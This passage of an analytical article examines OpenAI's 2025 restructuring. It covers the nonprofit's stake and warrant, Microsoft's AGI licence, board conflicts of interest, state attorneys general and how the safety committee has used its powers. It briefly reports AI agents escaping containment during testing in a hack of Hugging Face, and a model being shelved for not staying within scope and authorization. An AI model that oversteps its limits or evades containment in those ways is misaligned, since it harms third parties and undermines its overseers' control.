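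Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. This action is harder to classify because a subpoena lets a state collect evidence before it decides what to allege. Jennings could still choose among charity law, the Statement of No Objection and general law. A charity claim would be most natural in Delaware, whose law defines the duties of the nonprofit's directors. She would probably need to show that those directors knew, or should have known, about the danger and failed to act. In September, Not for Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the agents. A subpoena can uncover that kind of fact.

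The attorneys general have thus had considerable power, but the timing supports Whitmer's concern about relying on lawsuits. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July, and California sued almost four months later. The agents also did their damage during testing, before OpenAI released the models, so the SSC's power to halt a release could not have prevented it. The committee's wider right of approval over safety and security might have, if the committee had known enough to use it.

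## What the nonprofit gave up and received, and the first year's record

The attorneys general also had to judge whether the nonprofit was getting enough for what it gave up. Besides managing the company, the nonprofit had held a right to all profits above the investors' caps and exclusive control over any AGI that OpenAI built. It gave up both in October 2025. In return it received about 26% of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that lets it acquire more shares if they become at least ten times as valuable over 15 years. OpenAI described the extra equity as "significant" but did not disclose the number of shares.

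The nonprofit's stake was much larger than the $30 billion or so that the press reported in January 2025. Not for Private Gain calculated that the reported amount was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. But when Whitmer returned to 80,000 Hours in November, he said he could not tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the warrant or the current profit caps.

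### Why the profit caps are hard to price

An ordinary share pays the same fraction of the company's profits however large they are. The nonprofit's old right paid almost nothing until investors had reached their caps, and then it paid everything. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps had entitled investors to $1 trillion in total, and leave aside the warrant and the small equity stake the nonprofit held before 2025:

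| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Whether the old right or the shares are worth more depends on the chance of an extreme success. If OpenAI will pay its owners either $0.5 trillion or $10 trillion, and the larger sum has a 1% chance, the old right is worth $90 billion on average and the shares about $155 billion. If the chance is 5%, the old right is worth $450 billion and the shares about $254 billion. The two are worth the same at a chance of about 2%, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. The real calculation is harder because OpenAI set different caps for different investors and changed them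 over time.

The warrant partly makes up for this, since it also pays out only if the company does extremely well. Whitmer could imagine terms under which the stake and warrant together came close to the original caps, and others under which the warrant was "a total fig leaf". He thought the warrant was unlikely to be embarrassingly small. The nonprofit reportedly had its own investment bankers, and Jennings had made her decision depend on her financial advisers finding the deal fair. In its November 2025 statement, Not for Private Gain thought the new package was unlikely to match the old one in expected value.

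The campaign also worried that a 15-year deadline would reward the nonprofit for speed when the public needed caution, and that this might influence the SSC's decisions about releases. The caps also rewarded the nonprofit only for enormous success, but they had no deadline.

### The stake and the warrant by December 2026

The nonprofit's percentage stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since the restructuring, while the value of that stake has risen. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake shrank to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would then take about 86% of the other shareholders' votes, down from 90%.

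The first official figures came from the nonprofit's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to the newspaper's report as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT Home (2026) calls those rights warrants in its summary of the story.

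If that is correct, the warrant's publicly known value is now about a fifth of the value of the nonprofit's shares, which counts against the fig-leaf theory. But that value could reflect either a few shares that the nonprofit will probably receive or many that it probably won't. The public would need to know the number of shares, the price and the old caps to compare the two arrangements. Some of that may come out if OpenAI goes public, since a prospectus would normally describe outstanding warrants.

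The nonprofit has begun to spend, though slowly for its size. It promised $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", technical work to help society withstand AI's risks. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, IT Home reported. Not For Private Gain had complained in September that $1 billion a year was less than 1% of the nonprofit's assets, while US law requires private foundations to spend about 5%. The nonprofit is a public charity, so that rule does not apply to it, but 5% of $190 billion would be $9.5 billion.

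Large grants may also require the nonprofit to sell shares. Whitmer said that in his "best of all worlds" the nonprofit would have received a portion of the company's revenue, so it could fund its work without reducing its stake. Wiblin replied that the nonprofit would presumably have had to accept fewer shares in exchange.

### AGI and Microsoft's licence

Money could not replace the nonprofit's control of AGI. Under the old agreements, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights include AGI and last until 2032, and Microsoft can commercialise AGI independently. OpenAI's for-profit company can also sell AGI, subject to the SSC's powers over safety. Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to combine with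 a stock market listing.

Whitmer asked how the nonprofit could ensure that AGI benefits humanity when Microsoft, which the nonprofit does not control, has a licence to use it. The SSC can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but whether it could also stop Microsoft from using one depends on the licence, which Whitmer had not seen.

How much the public has lost depends on how AGI arrives. If one system quickly transforms the economy, its owner could gain extraordinary wealth and power, and a charity's right to step in at that moment would matter a great deal. If AGI spreads gradually through ordinary products, that moment may never come. Wiblin also thought governments should distribute the gains through taxes, because people should not have to depend on OpenAI's charity to pay their bills. Whitmer took the fast scenario seriously enough that the loss "stings for me personally", and stressed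 that this was his own view.

Altman told Time in August 2026 that he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI, as Not For Private Gain noted. Under the old terms, the nonprofit's board could have agreed that the system was AGI and denied Microsoft access to it.

### Whitmer's verdict against three baselines

Whitmer had no doubt that the result was better than the December 2024 plan, but he was less certain that it was better than OpenAI's previous structure. He said there was "at least a reasonable argument" that it was, but later said it was harder to call it a great deal by that standard. He thought it was "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been. He also wondered whether OpenAI had made an extreme first offer so that critics would celebrate a compromise, though he did not claim to know this.

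The coalition had likewise found the outcome much better than the first plan but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Whitmer went further, telling 80,000 Hours that the world would have been better off if someone had forced OpenAI to remain what it set out to be. He said he was not speaking for his coauthor Page Hedley, the advocacy group Encode or anyone else in the campaign.

A listener had sent in a more favorable view of the deal, arguing that the nonprofit's old control was a fiction because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The listener added that directors might take a narrower power more seriously if everyone had deliberately agreed to it, and that the attorneys general were now paying attention. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction" and wished its description of the past were untrue.

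The events of November 2023 support both sides. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, so its control was not purely fictional. But it took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The listener had a stronger argument about the attorneys general, who now hold regular meetings and have specific promises to enforce. However, they could have supervised the old structure more actively without OpenAI giving up anything.

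Wiblin offered a version of OpenAI's argument that its mission needs a competitive company. If the SSC makes OpenAI safer than its rivals, the public should want OpenAI at the frontier, but the investors it needs might never accept a charity controlling AGI. The best available compromise could then be for the nonprofit to give up that control but keep a veto on safety.

Whitmer accepted that the trade might be fair if those assumptions were true, but he repeated that he had seen little sign of OpenAI struggling to raise money. OpenAI's court filing about investors who could demand their money back is evidence against him, although it concerned the company's complicated capital structure. The filing supports removing the profit caps better than it supports surrendering AGI. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 shows that investors like the new structure, but not how much they would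 have invested under the old one. Wiblin did not fully believe his own argument, because he did not think OpenAI had shown itself to be more responsible than Anthropic, and probably not more than Google.

### Who sits on the boards

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the new structure would depend on the people running it. In November 2025 every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the SSC, also sat on the company's board. Whitmer saw one advantage in this overlap, because directors who decide something for the nonprofit do not then have to persuade a different group at the company. But they must keep track of which duty applies to each decision. He preferred having about two shared directors, with the rest serving on only one board.

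Not for Private Gain warned that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint the company's board would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That power would instead protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The attorneys general required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but training does not remove their conflict of interest.

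They also required the nonprofit to add, within a year, a second director who did not serve on the company's board. Whitmer wanted someone with deep expertise in AI safety and said that a "shill" for Altman would be a bad sign. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but put them on both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. His appointment meets Whitmer's criteria, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

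A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, which under the restructuring agreements means that they are not employees and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. However, the company's own board decides who qualifies, and Wiblin said OpenAI treated directors as independent if they held no direct equity in it.

In September, Not For Private Gain counted six directors on the company's nine-member board who had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They included Altman, who has invested in several of OpenAI's partners, and the chair, Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. If those ties disqualified all six, only three directors would be independent.

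Some ties are more serious than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's services does not obviously gain when OpenAI takes risks. Adam D'Angelo's position is more troubling because he sits on the SSC and his company, Quora, runs Poe, which sells access to OpenAI's models. If the SSC holds back a model, Poe cannot sell access to it. Wiblin pointed out in D'Angelo's favor that he seemed to have voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 despite that interest.

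### Whether the SSC has used its powers

Whitmer also looked for evidence that the nonprofit had overruled the company. The best evidence so far is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested a model delay, that its requests for more information had delayed releases many other times, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

This suggests that the SSC does more than approve whatever the company proposes. But Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain reported it, didn't include when or why the SSC asked for the delays. Since the SSC existed before the restructuring, some of the delays may have happened under the old structure. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the SSC, or that the delays did little to disrupt its plans.

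In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the SSC or the company's managers made the decision, so it isn't evidence for or against the nonprofit's control.

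Whitmer had said that relying on four volunteer directors without staff would be "a big failure mode". By September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired its first full-time employees in March, but for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. A private contract requires the company to supply the nonprofit with people and resources free of charge, so company employees may be helping the SSC supervise their own employer. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is hard to reconcile with the role that the attorneys general gave the SSC.

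OpenAI has been slow to provide the transparency Whitmer requested. The tax filing disclosed the warrant's value, but in September the Not For Private Gain campaign was still asking for the document setting out the SSC's powers. The company's first public report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when the campaign wrote. The campaign asked OpenAI to explain in the report how the SSC had exercised its authority, what staff the committee had, and what the company had told it about safety incidents.

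### The campaigners' assessments

In the same September report, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments from the restructuring agreements. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed compliance with eight more, often because it had no public evidence of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the company's support for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. OpenAI completed one of these four, the appointment of a second separate director, when it chose Christiano.

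The campaign based its doubts about the mission-only rule largely on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's failures there suggest poor safety management, but directors would have breached the rule only if they had considered something other than the mission, and the campaign had no direct evidence that they did.

Its criticism of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, was better supported. OpenAI had promised to review the policy at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so the policy did not mention the SSC's power to halt releases. It also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI had promised to write before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, although OpenAI had already said that Astra had critical cyber capabilities.

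OpenAI had addressed some of these concerns in August, when it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow its training of models in the meantime. It had earlier said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI with recognising the problem but objected that the new rules were coming only after a serious incident.

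The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring by campaigners who had also written to Bonta about the board in May 2026, is harsher and less careful. It concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it a last-minute move, although it came seven weeks before the deadline. It also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but later says this happened over roughly two years. The four include the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, both of which OpenAI closed in 2024.

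They also claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. They rely on Fortune (2026), which compared how OpenAI's filings described the mission over the years. Fortune quoted the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who feared that boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentioned it. The change in wording is a fair reason for concern, but the mission in the nonprofit's 2020 certificate was already to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". The mission-only rule also gives the company's directors a more specific obligation than the old descriptions did.

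The *Report Card* raises a more serious question about conflicts of interest. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, it reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. If so, D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, had a financial interest in both one of OpenAI's largest suppliers and a business that resells its models. The attorneys general could ask the company's board whether it still counts him as independent, and why.
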